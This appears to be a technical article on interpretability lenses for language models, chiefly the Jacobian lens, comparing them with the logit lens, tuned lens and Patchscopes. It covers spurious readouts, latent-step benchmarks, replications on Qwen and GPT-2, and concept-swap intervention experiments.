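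Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head that suggests how a nationality might appear in the readout at an unrelated word. At words in British spelling, such as "labour" and "honour", the head attends to earlier words for Commonwealth countries, such as "Australian" and "Canadian". Judging by its weights, it then copies the country into the activation at the British-spelled word. The researchers speculate that this helps the model identify the speaker when a text involves several nationalities. A readout at "labour" might then include "Australian", which would describe the speaker rather than the subject of the sentence.

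In that case the country appears earlier in the text. Anyone claiming that a listed word is absent from the text has to search everything the model has read, including the instructions. In a related experiment, a prompt merely mentioned a concept, such as an animal, and the model then copied an unrelated sentence. The concept still reached the top of the J-lens list in most trials. An instruction can also add a word that is false of the text. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, "past" rose on the list.

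Two decoding methods gave different results on a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 replied entirely in Russian to a message in English. The user had written about despair late at night and mentioned drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. A natural language autoencoder's output indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka", the first cue pointing to Russian culture. Gurnee and colleagues instead gave an auditing agent J-lens lists, and the agent found no words specific to Russia at those early positions.

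The J-lens may have missed the association, since the agent saw only the top 25 words at one layer. Or the autoencoder may have added it, as other language-model decoders did in the experiments on invented people. The benchmark can't show which happened, because its reference answers came from the autoencoder study. The reply in Russian shows that the model settled on the language at some point, but not when. It also doesn't show that the user is Russian, since the model could carry and use that association and still be wrong about the person.

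### A constructed quotation

A quotation on its own can evoke several kinds of association at once. In this invented example, a model reads "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times", the opening of Charles Dickens's novel *A Tale of Two Cities*. The readout from a middle layer at the second "times" has five words.

| Word | Link to the quotation | Spurious reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dickens | He wrote the novel | The text mentions Dickens |
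| London | Part of the story takes place there, and the novel came out there | The speaker is in London |
| Revolution | The story runs into the French Revolution | The sentence describes an uprising |
| Victorian | The novel dates from 1859 | The story takes place in Victorian England |
| York | *The New York Times* ends in the same word | The text concerns a place called York |

"Dickens" and "Victorian" describe the source, "Revolution" describes the novel's subject, "London" fits both, and "York" fits neither. The other four are true associations, but each could mislead someone who doesn't recognize the line. For example, the story begins in 1775, 62 years before Victoria became queen, so a reader who took "Victorian" to describe the setting would place it in the wrong century.

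Rewording the sentence would help to separate these cases. "The period was both excellent and terrible" keeps most of the meaning but loses the famous wording. If "Dickens" disappeared from the list, it probably came from the quotation's wording. An unrelated phrase that also ends in "times", such as "she rang the bell three times", would help to check whether "York" comes from that word. These tests would show which part of the text produces the association, but not whether the model uses it.

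### English words between French and Chinese

A list can include the name of a passage's language even when the passage never states it, as with the Spanish passage that Gurnee and colleagues used in an intervention experiment. The listed words can also be in a language that appears nowhere in the prompt, a related surprise to which researchers have paid more attention.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" and a blank for the Chinese. The final layer of the 7-billion-parameter model correctly ranks 花 first, but in intermediate layers the logit lens ranks the English word "flower" first. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because it would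 have shown the Chinese output at those layers.

Wendler and colleagues tested whether "flower" was typical by choosing 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They tracked the probability of each Chinese word and its English translation at the last position of the prompt, layer by layer, in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models had to translate into Chinese, fill a gap in a Chinese sentence or repeat a Chinese word.

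In the first two tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The logit lens's distribution there had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits it would have if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It then declined while that of the Chinese word slowly grew, overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. In the repetition task, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. When the models repeated words in French, German or Russian, the English word still rose first.

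Wendler and colleagues analysed the activations as points in space and suggest that the middle layers work in a "concept space", which is partly orthogonal to the directions for tokens of particular languages but closer to English than to the others. On this view, "flower" comes first because it is the nearest label for a concept that has not yet become a word in any language. The model never produces an English translation on the way, so they reject the literal version of the popular explanation that such a model thinks in English and translates at the last moment.

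Nanda, reviewing a later J-lens result, worries that even the apparent closeness to English could be spurious, and his argument applies here too. He expects the unembedding matrix to have similar rows for "flower" and 花, differing mostly by a component for the language. The English rows may be slightly longer, perhaps because English tokens are more common, and longer rows reach the top of a list more often.

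Suppose an activation makes the same angle with the unembedding rows for 花 and "flower". If 花 scores 10 and the row for "flower" is 20 per cent longer, "flower" scores 12. The softmax then makes "flower" e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as 花, even though the activation contains nothing specific to English.

Row lengths are the same at every layer, so they can't explain why the Chinese word ends up with the highest score. The later layers must add something that favours Chinese. But row length could explain why a neutral concept looks English at earlier layers. Dividing each score by the length of its row would test this.

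### Does the English word do any work?

Nanda was reviewing a result from a prompt that asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), which is 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the J-lens listed the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". The logit lens gave similar English words. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens coordinates of "big" and "bigger" with those of "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed to 长 ("long"). They conclude that the model "in some sense" thinks in English in its middle layers.

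The swap shows that the directions labelled with English words affect a Chinese answer, so the words' appearance in the readout is not just an accident of the ranking. But it does not show that the directions matter because they are English. A swap adds a multiple of the difference between the two words' vectors, so anything they share cancels out, including any component for English.

A toy example with three coordinates makes this concrete. They stand for "big", "long" and "English", in that order. Let the vectors for the two English words be

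v_big = (1, 0, 0.5)
v_long = (0, 1, 0.5)

and let the activation be h = (1, 0, 0), which means "big" in no particular language. The best fit to h from these two vectors uses 0.83 of v_big and −0.17 of v_long. Exchanging the two coefficients adds exactly v_long − v_big, which is (−1, 1, 0), so the new activation is (0, 1, 0). It now means "long" in no particular language. The swap has worked perfectly, yet the English coordinate was 0 before and after.

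Gurnee and colleagues also report results that suggest concepts are shared between languages. They looked at transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's multilayer perceptrons using more interpretable features. Each feature has one vector for what activates it and another for what it writes, and the J-lens can decode both. For one feature, the first vector gave words for water in several languages, including English ("water"), Portuguese ("água") and French ("eau"), together with common French words such as "avec" and "dans". The second vector gave "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea". The feature therefore seems to combine the concept of water with the fact that the text is French, and to write the French word.

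The readout of a similar feature for the French word "jeu" ("game") lists the letter j in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic scripts. Someone who saw only the Devanagari letter might conclude that the model was about to write Hindi, when it was about to begin a French word.

Readouts of English text can also include words in other languages. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, its J-lens list included "fake", "injection" and the Chinese character for "fake". Nanda reports that in Qwen 3.6 27B, the Chinese characters for "what does this mean" appear on ambiguous sentences and seem to help the model process them. The J-lens lists only single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens in English may appear only under its Chinese label. The Chinese characters therefore need not mean that Qwen switches to Chinese to handle ambiguity.

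The language of a J-lens list also depends on the text used to compute the lens. In the comparison of English and Chinese lenses described earlier, the same activation could give "London" with one lens and the Chinese name for London with the other. The antonym experiment would be worth repeating with a lens computed from Chinese text. The objection about row length applies to Wendler and colleagues' results, but this one doesn't, because the logit lens isn't computed from text.

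Nanda thinks that, on balance, Gurnee and colleagues' evidence suggests that their models represent concepts in English by default, though he suspects that Chinese models use a mix of Chinese and English. The published results more firmly support the narrower claim that when "flower" appears halfway through a translation, the activation very probably encodes the concept of a flower. The English label is weak evidence about which language the model is computing in.

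A better test might use English words with two meanings. The French words "printemps" (the season) and "ressort" (a metal coil) both translate as "spring". If a model represented "ressort" by way of the English word, the activation should also carry some trace of the season. That trace would not be expected if the model used a concept of a coil shared across languages.

### From a single case to a rate

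*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, gives an example that anyone can repeat on Google's Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the last position, the J-lens ranks "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, its list shifts to body parts, with "legs" and "claws". The logit lens shows continuations such as "been" and "not" until "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29.

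"Spiders" is the subject of the text and "legs" is a likely continuation, but "claws" is neither. Spiders do have small claws on their feet, so the model may have recalled a true fact, or the word may be there because it resembles "legs". The list can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows only that this decoder can retrieve the word from this activation. *J-Space* notes that even "spider" looks convincing partly because we already know the intended answer, and that only an intervention can show whether the model used the concept.

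More published examples would not show how often such words mislead people, because researchers tend to publish lists that make sense and figures rarely include the positions where nothing interesting appeared. Gurnee and colleagues report that they could not make sense of the top words at some positions, and that they have not systematically studied how often this happens. Nanda expects false positives but does not estimate their rate.

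To measure the rate of spurious readings, researchers would have to choose the passages, layers and positions before looking at any lists. They could take 200 passages and read the top ten words at one layer, at the last full stop of each passage, for a total of 2,000 words. Full stops are a sensible choice because Nanda notes that the model seems to store summaries of sentences there. The oracle lens, which decodes activations into phrases, also tended to comment on the situation at full stops and line breaks, and to predict the coming text elsewhere. Judges with access to the source could record whether each place, person or language among the 2,000 words was true, and whether it described the text, its source or neither. Other people, who see only the lists, could then say what they think each passage is about. The rate would be the share of passages they get wrong because of a listed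 word.

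## Tests against intermediate answers that are known in advance

Researchers measure how often a lens finds a latent concept by writing questions that a model can hardly answer without an unstated intermediate step. They choose the word for that step before looking at any lens's list of words, then check how high each lens ranks it. If a lens misses the word on a prompt, they count that as a failure.

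Choosing the word in advance also makes a chance match unlikely. If each of 60 layers gave a list of ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a given word would have at most a 0.4 per cent chance of appearing on any of the lists.

### Six kinds of unstated step

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the three lenses. In each prompt, the word for the unstated step is a single token that is neither in the text nor the model's predicted output. A lens that only repeats the input or predicts the output should therefore fail. They applied the lenses at one chosen position in each prompt.

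The examples below are constructed, except for the Chinese one, which comes from their paper.

| Task family | Example | Unstated word | J-lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop facts | "The capital of the country where sushi comes from is" | Japan | Modest |
| Association | "She packed sunscreen, a towel and a bucket" | beach | Modest |
| Multilingual | The opposite of 小 ("small"), asked in Chinese | big | Substantial |
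| Order of operations | (2 + 6) × 3 = | 8 | Substantial |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "rain" | the planned rhyme, such as "train" | Substantial |
| Typo | "He poured the mlik into" | milk | Substantial |

A word counts as recovered at k if it ranks among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of words recovered. Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against log k for a range of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the right word first scores 1.

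Suppose k runs from 1 to 100, and the best ranks a lens gives to four words are 1, 10, 50 and 400. A word with best rank r counts as recovered for every k from r upwards, so it covers a fraction 1 − log r / log 100 of the log-scaled k axis. The four words contribute 1, 0.5, 0.15 and 0, so the lens scores 1.65 / 4 = 0.41. Moving a word from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

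The J-lens scored highest in all six families, and the tuned lens scored lowest. In association and poetry, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. At the positions chosen for those two families, the next token is a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict that token does little to make it list the concept.

A word counts if it appears at any layer, so finding it early doesn't raise the score. On the question whose unstated step is "Mars", the logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" until about 58 per cent of the way through the model, and listed "Mars" after that. Both lenses would get credit for the word. The J-lens may therefore be more useful for seeing what the model represents halfway through than its modest leads suggest.

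The score also assumes that the model takes the step the researchers had in mind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda suggests that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general direction for Frenchness with a direction for capital cities, and reach "Paris" without identifying France as a separate step. The test would then wrongly penalize a lens that omitted "France" and credit one that listed it only because the word also matches the Frenchness direction. Nanda considers this explanation unlikely for the Claude models because of the swap experiments, but a readout test alone can't rule it out.

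### Names of more than one token

All the words in the main comparison are single tokens, which suits the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues also tested 126 multi-hop prompts with unstated words of one to four tokens, counting how often each lens placed the word in its top ten. The J-lens did well on single tokens but became much worse as the words grew longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. Their template lens, which has one vector for each whole word, did about equally well at every length. The results in the table above therefore provide little evidence about concepts whose names take several tokens, including most authors and many places.

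*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, scores long names more leniently. It takes the first token of each content word in a name and uses the best rank among them, so "Golden Gate Bridge" scores well if "Golden", "Gate" or "Bridge" ranks high. This rule credits the lens for a recognizable fragment, but it also gives longer names more chances to match, and "Bridge" could refer to any bridge. The study removes tokens shared by two entities with different roles in the same question, so one token can't count as evidence for both.

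### Which parts of the recipe matter

Gurnee and colleagues ran the same tests on variants of the J-lens for Sonnet 4.5. In one variant they held attention fixed, so that changing an activation could affect what later positions copy but not which positions they copy from. In others they took the median of the Jacobians instead of the mean, or measured the effect at the last layer instead of the second-to-last. They describe the results as fairly consistent, with a small advantage for the mean and the second-to-last layer.

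Variants limited to a single position scored only slightly higher than the logit lens, even though their lists looked better in the late-middle layers. Nanda suggests that the score doesn't reflect this improvement because the unstated word is probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens can also find it.

A theory of the J-lens suggests why later positions help. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, ask which directions survive the averaging. For a nudge of length 1 in direction v, the size of the averaged effect is

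‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect in individual cases. The factor ρ_τ measures how well the effects agree across later positions, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both factors lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a nudge towards a topic changes the final activation by +1 at each of the next two positions. The average is 1, so ρ_τ = 1. A nudge towards a part of speech might change it by +1 at the first position and −1 at the second. Each effect is just as large, but the average is 0, so ρ_τ = 0 and the lens misses this direction. An unstated step such as "Japan" probably behaves more like a topic, because it stays relevant for several words.

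The J-lens averages a concept's effects across contexts, so opposite effects partly cancel. If a concept changes the final activation by +1 in three quarters of contexts and by −1 in the rest, the average is 0.5, and its agreement across contexts, ρ_c, is 0.5. The J-lens can therefore underrate a concept that the model relies on heavily but uses differently from one text to another. Ostrow and colleagues checked the theory on a small transformer and on an optimal statistical predictor, both of which inferred hidden states from a sequence of tokens. The results support their account of what averaging favours but do not show how many concepts the lens misses in a large model.

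A small number of prompts is enough to compute the average. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues tried between 1 and 1,000 prompts. The J-lens already beat both other lenses with ten, and more prompts helped only modestly. Nanda calls the lens from ten prompts almost as good as the one from a thousand, and even the lens from a single prompt "pretty respectable". His group also computed a J-lens for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from four prompts. It seemed to do reasonably well on their tests, though they did not check it closely.

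This is less surprising if each prompt's Jacobian is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that prompt. If both parts have size 1 and the specific parts point in random directions, averaging over n prompts shrinks the specific part to about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten prompts and 0.03 for a thousand. The first ten prompts remove about two thirds of the specific part, and the next 990 remove most of the rest. Averaging would not shrink a bias that all the prompts share, such as one from being in the same language.

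### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two scholars of the MATS research programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts and wrote new questions to suit the model's abilities. For comparison, they used the logit lens to look for the same English words, and the J-lens to look for the final answer and the Chinese word for the unstated step.

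Each lens's score is the harmonic mean of its ranks, which is the number of prompts divided by the sum of 1/rank. For ranks of 1, 10 and 100, this gives 3 / 1.11 = 2.7, while the ordinary mean is 37. A few successes can therefore make the score look good even if the lens fails on most prompts.

The multilingual and typo results replicated. The multi-hop results at first looked like a weak success, but swap interventions then suggested that the questions were too easy and involved closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic results failed to replicate. Nanda thinks that his group may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be less capable than the Claude models. The poetry failure is evidence about the lens only if Qwen can be shown to plan its rhymes ahead. For arithmetic, it would help to test only questions that the model answers correctly, although it could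 still reach a correct answer without computing the expected intermediate one.

Scores on the association task were low, but Nanda counts it as a successful replication. When the group looked through examples, relevant words ranked much higher than others. The scoring accepted only one word per prompt, although a text can evoke many words equally well, unlike an arithmetic step, which has one right value. For the beach example above, a list that begins with "ocean", "sand" and "vacation" would fail if the answer key contained only "beach".

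A key that accepts only one word can give even a perfect lens a poor score. In the earlier experiment on sea creatures, the lists at a single "the" contained 22 words on the theme. Suppose a text evokes 22 words equally strongly, and a perfect lens ranks them as its top 22 in random order. On average, it puts the accepted word first in only one of 22 prompts, and its harmonic mean rank is about 6, compared with 1 for a perfect lens on an arithmetic question.

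Accepting every related word has the opposite problem. If 200 of 150,000 tokens count as correct and a match at any of 60 layers is enough, random top-ten lists would produce a match up to 55 per cent of the time, depending on how much the layers' lists overlap. A broad key is therefore useful only if researchers also check how often it matches readouts from other texts. Nanda's group did not report such a control for association, so their impression that the words were relevant is encouraging but hard to measure.

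### Tests that score the next token

The attempted replication on GPT-2 scored each lens by how high it ranked the token that the model itself predicted next, so it did not test unstated intermediate steps. On the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 Medium (355 million), it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, where the typical ranks were 221 and 220.

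This metric favours the logit lens, which scores an activation as if it were about to produce the next token. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that, on Claude, the J-lens matched the model's next-token probabilities worst of the three lenses, behind the logit lens through most of the network, yet recovered the most unstated words. A lens can therefore be worse at next-token prediction but better at finding latent concepts, so the GPT-2 result does not contradict the results on Claude.

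A second GPT-2 test is harder to dismiss. Since the J-lens averages over later positions, the experimenter also measured how well each lens predicted tokens up to five positions ahead. At layer 9 of the smallest model, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats (units of log-probability). A gap of 8 nats means it gave the right token about a three-thousandth of the probability that the logit lens did. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap was 5 nats at the first distance and about 7 at the others. A lens designed around future tokens should not do this badly, even though predicting the exact words of a continuation, many of which are common words, differs from listing the concepts behind it. Something about GPT-2 or the way the experimenter computed the lens seems to have caused the poor result.

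Model size and GPT-2's extreme activation values are more likely explanations than the number of fitting texts. The experimenter got essentially the same result with 150 texts as with the original 30, and ten were enough for Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out early positions helped a lot on GPT-2 but brought no meaningful improvement when Gurnee and colleagues tried it on Claude.

*JLence*, a code repository in which a programmer reproduced J-lens experiments on a laptop, also suggests that model size matters. It measures how often each lens's top word matches the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens tied with the J-lens or beat it. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens did better, with 11 per cent against 3 per cent at layer 19. The J-lens also led in the middle of Gemma-2-9b, before the logit lens overtook it near the end. The effect of size on this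 metric isn't settled, though, because these figures don't fully agree with the result on Claude, where the J-lens did worst through most of the network.

The same repository compares the lenses on a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The table shows the rank of "Paris", where 0 is the top of the list.

| Model | J-lens | Logit lens in the middle layers | Logit lens finds "Paris" from |
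|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 in layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 in layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | about layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 in layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | layer 31 |

The J-lens is far ahead in all four models, but this is a single prompt, and "Paris" is the answer to the question, while the unstated step is "France". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" came first at layer 6, just before "Paris" rose, as one would expect if the model identified the country first. On Gemma-2-9b, the two words stood next to each other from layer 25 to layer 40, so that readout does not show which came first. Gurnee and colleagues also criticize the tuned lens for listing the answer many layers early. The J-lens seems to do some of this too when the answer is closely related to the step before it.

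### When two methods agree

When the intermediate answers are not known, researchers can compare one decoding method with another. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses at every layer. In roughly the first third of the model, the lenses almost never had the same top word. From about 38 to 58 per cent of the depth, the cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit-lens vectors rose from near 0 to about 0.7, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The top words still seldom matched. They matched more often in the later layers, and in the last few all three lenses converged on the model's prediction.

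If different lenses give the same word near the model's final layer, that is weak evidence for the word, because the lenses do nearly the same calculation there. Agreement in the middle layers would be more informative, but the lenses rarely agree there.

Patchscopes works differently enough from a lens to be a better check. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both Patchscopes and the logit lens to judge, at each step of a model's written reasoning, whether the model had already settled on the correct final answer. For the logit lens, their main analysis required the answer's token to have a probability above 30 per cent. Over 8,864 steps from three models and seven sets of problems, the two methods agreed on 75.6 per cent of steps at middle layers and 74.7 per cent at final layers.

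When the two methods disagreed, it was nearly always because Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens did not. At middle layers, this happened in 24.4 per cent of steps, and the reverse happened in 0.0 per cent. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some answers but rarely produces false positives.

The published agreement between the logit lens and Patchscopes is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two may agree mainly on steps where neither detects an answer. In the middle layers, they agreed on 75.6 per cent of steps, and Patchscopes alone detected an answer in the other 24.4 per cent. A lens that never detected an answer would produce the same figures if Patchscopes detected one in 24.4 per cent of steps. The logit lens may well come close to this case, because in Llama-3.1-8B the probability of the answer mostly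 built up in the last 13 per cent of layers. To show that the two methods detect the same answers, one would need to know how often both detected one.

The extra detections by Patchscopes could also be errors, because its decoding run may add an answer that the activation did not yet contain. A third explanation is possible at the final layer, where the logit lens is the model's own output computation. A negative result there means only that the model isn't about to write the answer. The model may already have computed the answer even if the next word it writes is "therefore".

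Tuned lenses trained for the same paper agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2 per cent of steps in four combinations of model and problem set. The same caution applies, since two methods that both give a negative result on almost every step will agree on almost every step. Because the whole comparison concerns final answers, it provides little evidence about unstated steps such as "Japan".

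### Wrong words on the list

The tests with answer keys measure how often a lens misses a concept, but they penalize a wrong word only if it pushes the right one down the ranking. Suppose two lenses both rank "Japan" third. One has "Tokyo" and "Asia" above it, and the other has "Peru" and "violin". Pass@k gives both lenses the same score, regardless of which words they rank below third.

For the Eiffel Tower prompt, *JLence* mentions "Rome", "Venice" and "Italy" among the words that the J-lens listed in the middle layers. The repository groups them as geographical terms and counts the prompt as a success because "Paris" ranks high. But someone who saw the list without the question might reasonably have guessed that the text was about Italy.

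Researchers could count such errors by also checking for the wrong country, recording how often "Italy" reaches the top ten on questions about France and vice versa. This check is particularly important for lenses tuned on such tests, such as the J++-lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, because tuning could also bring more wrong words into the rest of the list with little effect on the score.

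Gurnee and colleagues did count wrong entries in one experiment. They had models copy a sentence while keeping track of the line's width in characters. Whenever a number ranked first in the J-lens list, they checked whether it was the true width. On Claude Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 per cent of these numbers were right, depending on the wording of the instruction. At least 44 per cent were therefore wrong, but the lens may not have caused all of these errors. Counting characters silently is hard for a language model, and if the model miscounted, a correct readout would also show the wrong number.

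## Intervention experiments: does the answer change when the named concept is changed?

A lens can list the right intermediate answer on every prompt without showing whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the named concept inside the activation and look at the output. If a model uses the concept "spider" to work out how many legs an animal has, replacing that concept with "ant" should change the answer from eight to six.

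### From spider to ant

Most of these experiments come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To swap two words, Gurnee and colleagues take their J-lens vectors and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. They then compute

c = V⁺ h
h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse of V, V⁺, gives the two coefficients, c, with which the vectors best approximate the activation h. The function σ swaps these coefficients, so the new activation has as much of the second word as the old one had of the first. Any part of h that the two vectors can't reproduce stays the same.

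Suppose the activation is h = (3, 0, 2), with v_spider = (1, 0, 0) and v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two vectors overlap, so a ranked list would show "spider" at 3 and "ant" at 1.8. The pseudoinverse accounts for the overlap and gives c = (3, 0), meaning three units of spider and no ant. Exchanging the coefficients adds 3v_ant − 3v_spider = (−1.2, 2.4, 0), which changes the activation to (1.8, 2.4, 2). The third coordinate, which might encode that the question is about legs, stays the same.

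Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Neither animal's name occurs in the prompt or the answer.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step factual questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category. The model's top answer matched the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors changed the answer substantially less often on all three models. J-lens swaps were much less effective for concepts whose names take several tokens.

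A swap can also affect words that come before the concept. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens listed "fight", and the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The model writes "morning" before the rhyme, so the planned rhyme must have affected the word before it.

In another test, the model had chosen option A and learned that the outcome made it either happy or sad. It then had to answer with a single letter, A or B. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens listed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these concepts between the two prompts reversed the choice in both directions. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds this result particularly hard to explain unless the model first chooses a strategy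 and then the letter that fits it.

### One country, four questions

If the model stores a concept in a form that many later computations can use, one swap should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is". France is named in the prompt, so it isn't a latent concept, but the swap works the same way.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, swapping "France" for "China" gave "Beijing" for the capital, "Chinese" for the language, "Asia" for the continent and "Yuan" for the currency. The researchers made the same edit each time. Anthropic argues that all four answers must therefore draw on one shared representation, since editing one of several separate copies could have changed only one answer.

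Countries were the best case. The full test had 192 swaps, covering countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The matching answer came first in 76 of them:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

When a swap failed, the original answer usually still ranked first and the matching answer appeared further down. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101.

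Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps tended to fail when the activation contained little of the original word's vector. This follows partly from the formula. If the activation in the spider example had 0.3 units of spider instead of 3, exchanging the coefficients would move it only a tenth as far. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a concept. For example, the model may use small numbers without the J-space, or represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match.

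### Used for one task and not for another

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model a passage in Spanish that never names its language. They followed it with different tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
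| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the passage, and the model still detected it after the swap. When they repeated the experiment with eight passages, the model's answers about the language changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, but the swap had little effect on how it continued the passage or whether it detected the foreign sentence.

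The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, but the model used the association only when it named an author, not when it continued the text. The readouts alone could not have revealed this difference. Anyone who says that a model "uses" a word in the readouts therefore needs to specify for which task.

The swap in this experiment covered only the question, so the activations at the passage still contained "Spanish", and the model could have drawn on them through attention while it continued the text. A related experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. It used passages broken into lines of a fixed width, and the swap replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

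When the researchers asked for the width of one passage, the model's answer changed from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S. But when the model continued the passage, it broke the line in the same place as before. Across 11 passages, numbers were almost absent from the readouts during this task, although the model needs the width to know where to break the line. As with the passage in British spelling, the model used information that the readouts omitted.

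Whether a model uses a concept can depend on the layer. In the earlier experiment on travellers who visit the Louvre, deleting "France" in the first part of the J-lens's useful range of layers impaired only the model's ability to avoid naming the country. Deleting it in the last part, from 75 to 92 per cent of the model's depth, made the model less likely to say "France" whether it was supposed to name the country or avoid naming it. At that depth, the "France" direction seems to represent an intention to output the word.

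Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the ten most active J-lens directions during 14 tasks to see which tasks depend on the J-space in general. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. With the strongest version of the deletion, its accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

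### A small part of the vector

Swapping concepts along J-lens vectors shows that these vectors affect the answer, but another direction for the same concept might work just as well. For comparison, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They asked the model to "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts.

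They then split this vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part is the sum of 16 J-lens vectors, with non-negative coefficients, that comes closest to the original vector. It accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

The test asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model would have said "soccer", the researchers might swap it for "rugby". They used only replacements from outside the model's ten likeliest answers, and counted how often the replacement reached the top five:

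| What they swapped | Replacement in the top five |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space parts of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

The researchers rescaled all the edits to the same size. The J-space part accounts for 6.5 per cent of the variance, so it is about √0.065 = 0.25 times as long as the whole vector, while the remainder is √0.935 = 0.97 times as long. Making their lengths equal enlarges the J-space part almost four times as much as the remainder. The experiment shows that the J-space part has far more effect for its length, but the rescaling makes its advantage over the remainder look larger than it is in an ordinary activation.

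The small effect of the remainder could also have passed through the J-space if later layers detected "rugby" in the remainder and wrote it there. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, which means holding them at their values from an unmodified run in every layer and at every position. The effect then fell from 5 per cent to zero.

This control is weaker than it looks because the model has to say "rugby" to succeed. Near the last layer, the J-lens vector for "rugby" is almost the same as the direction that raises the word's output score, so clamping it there would tend to block the word regardless of where the concept came from.

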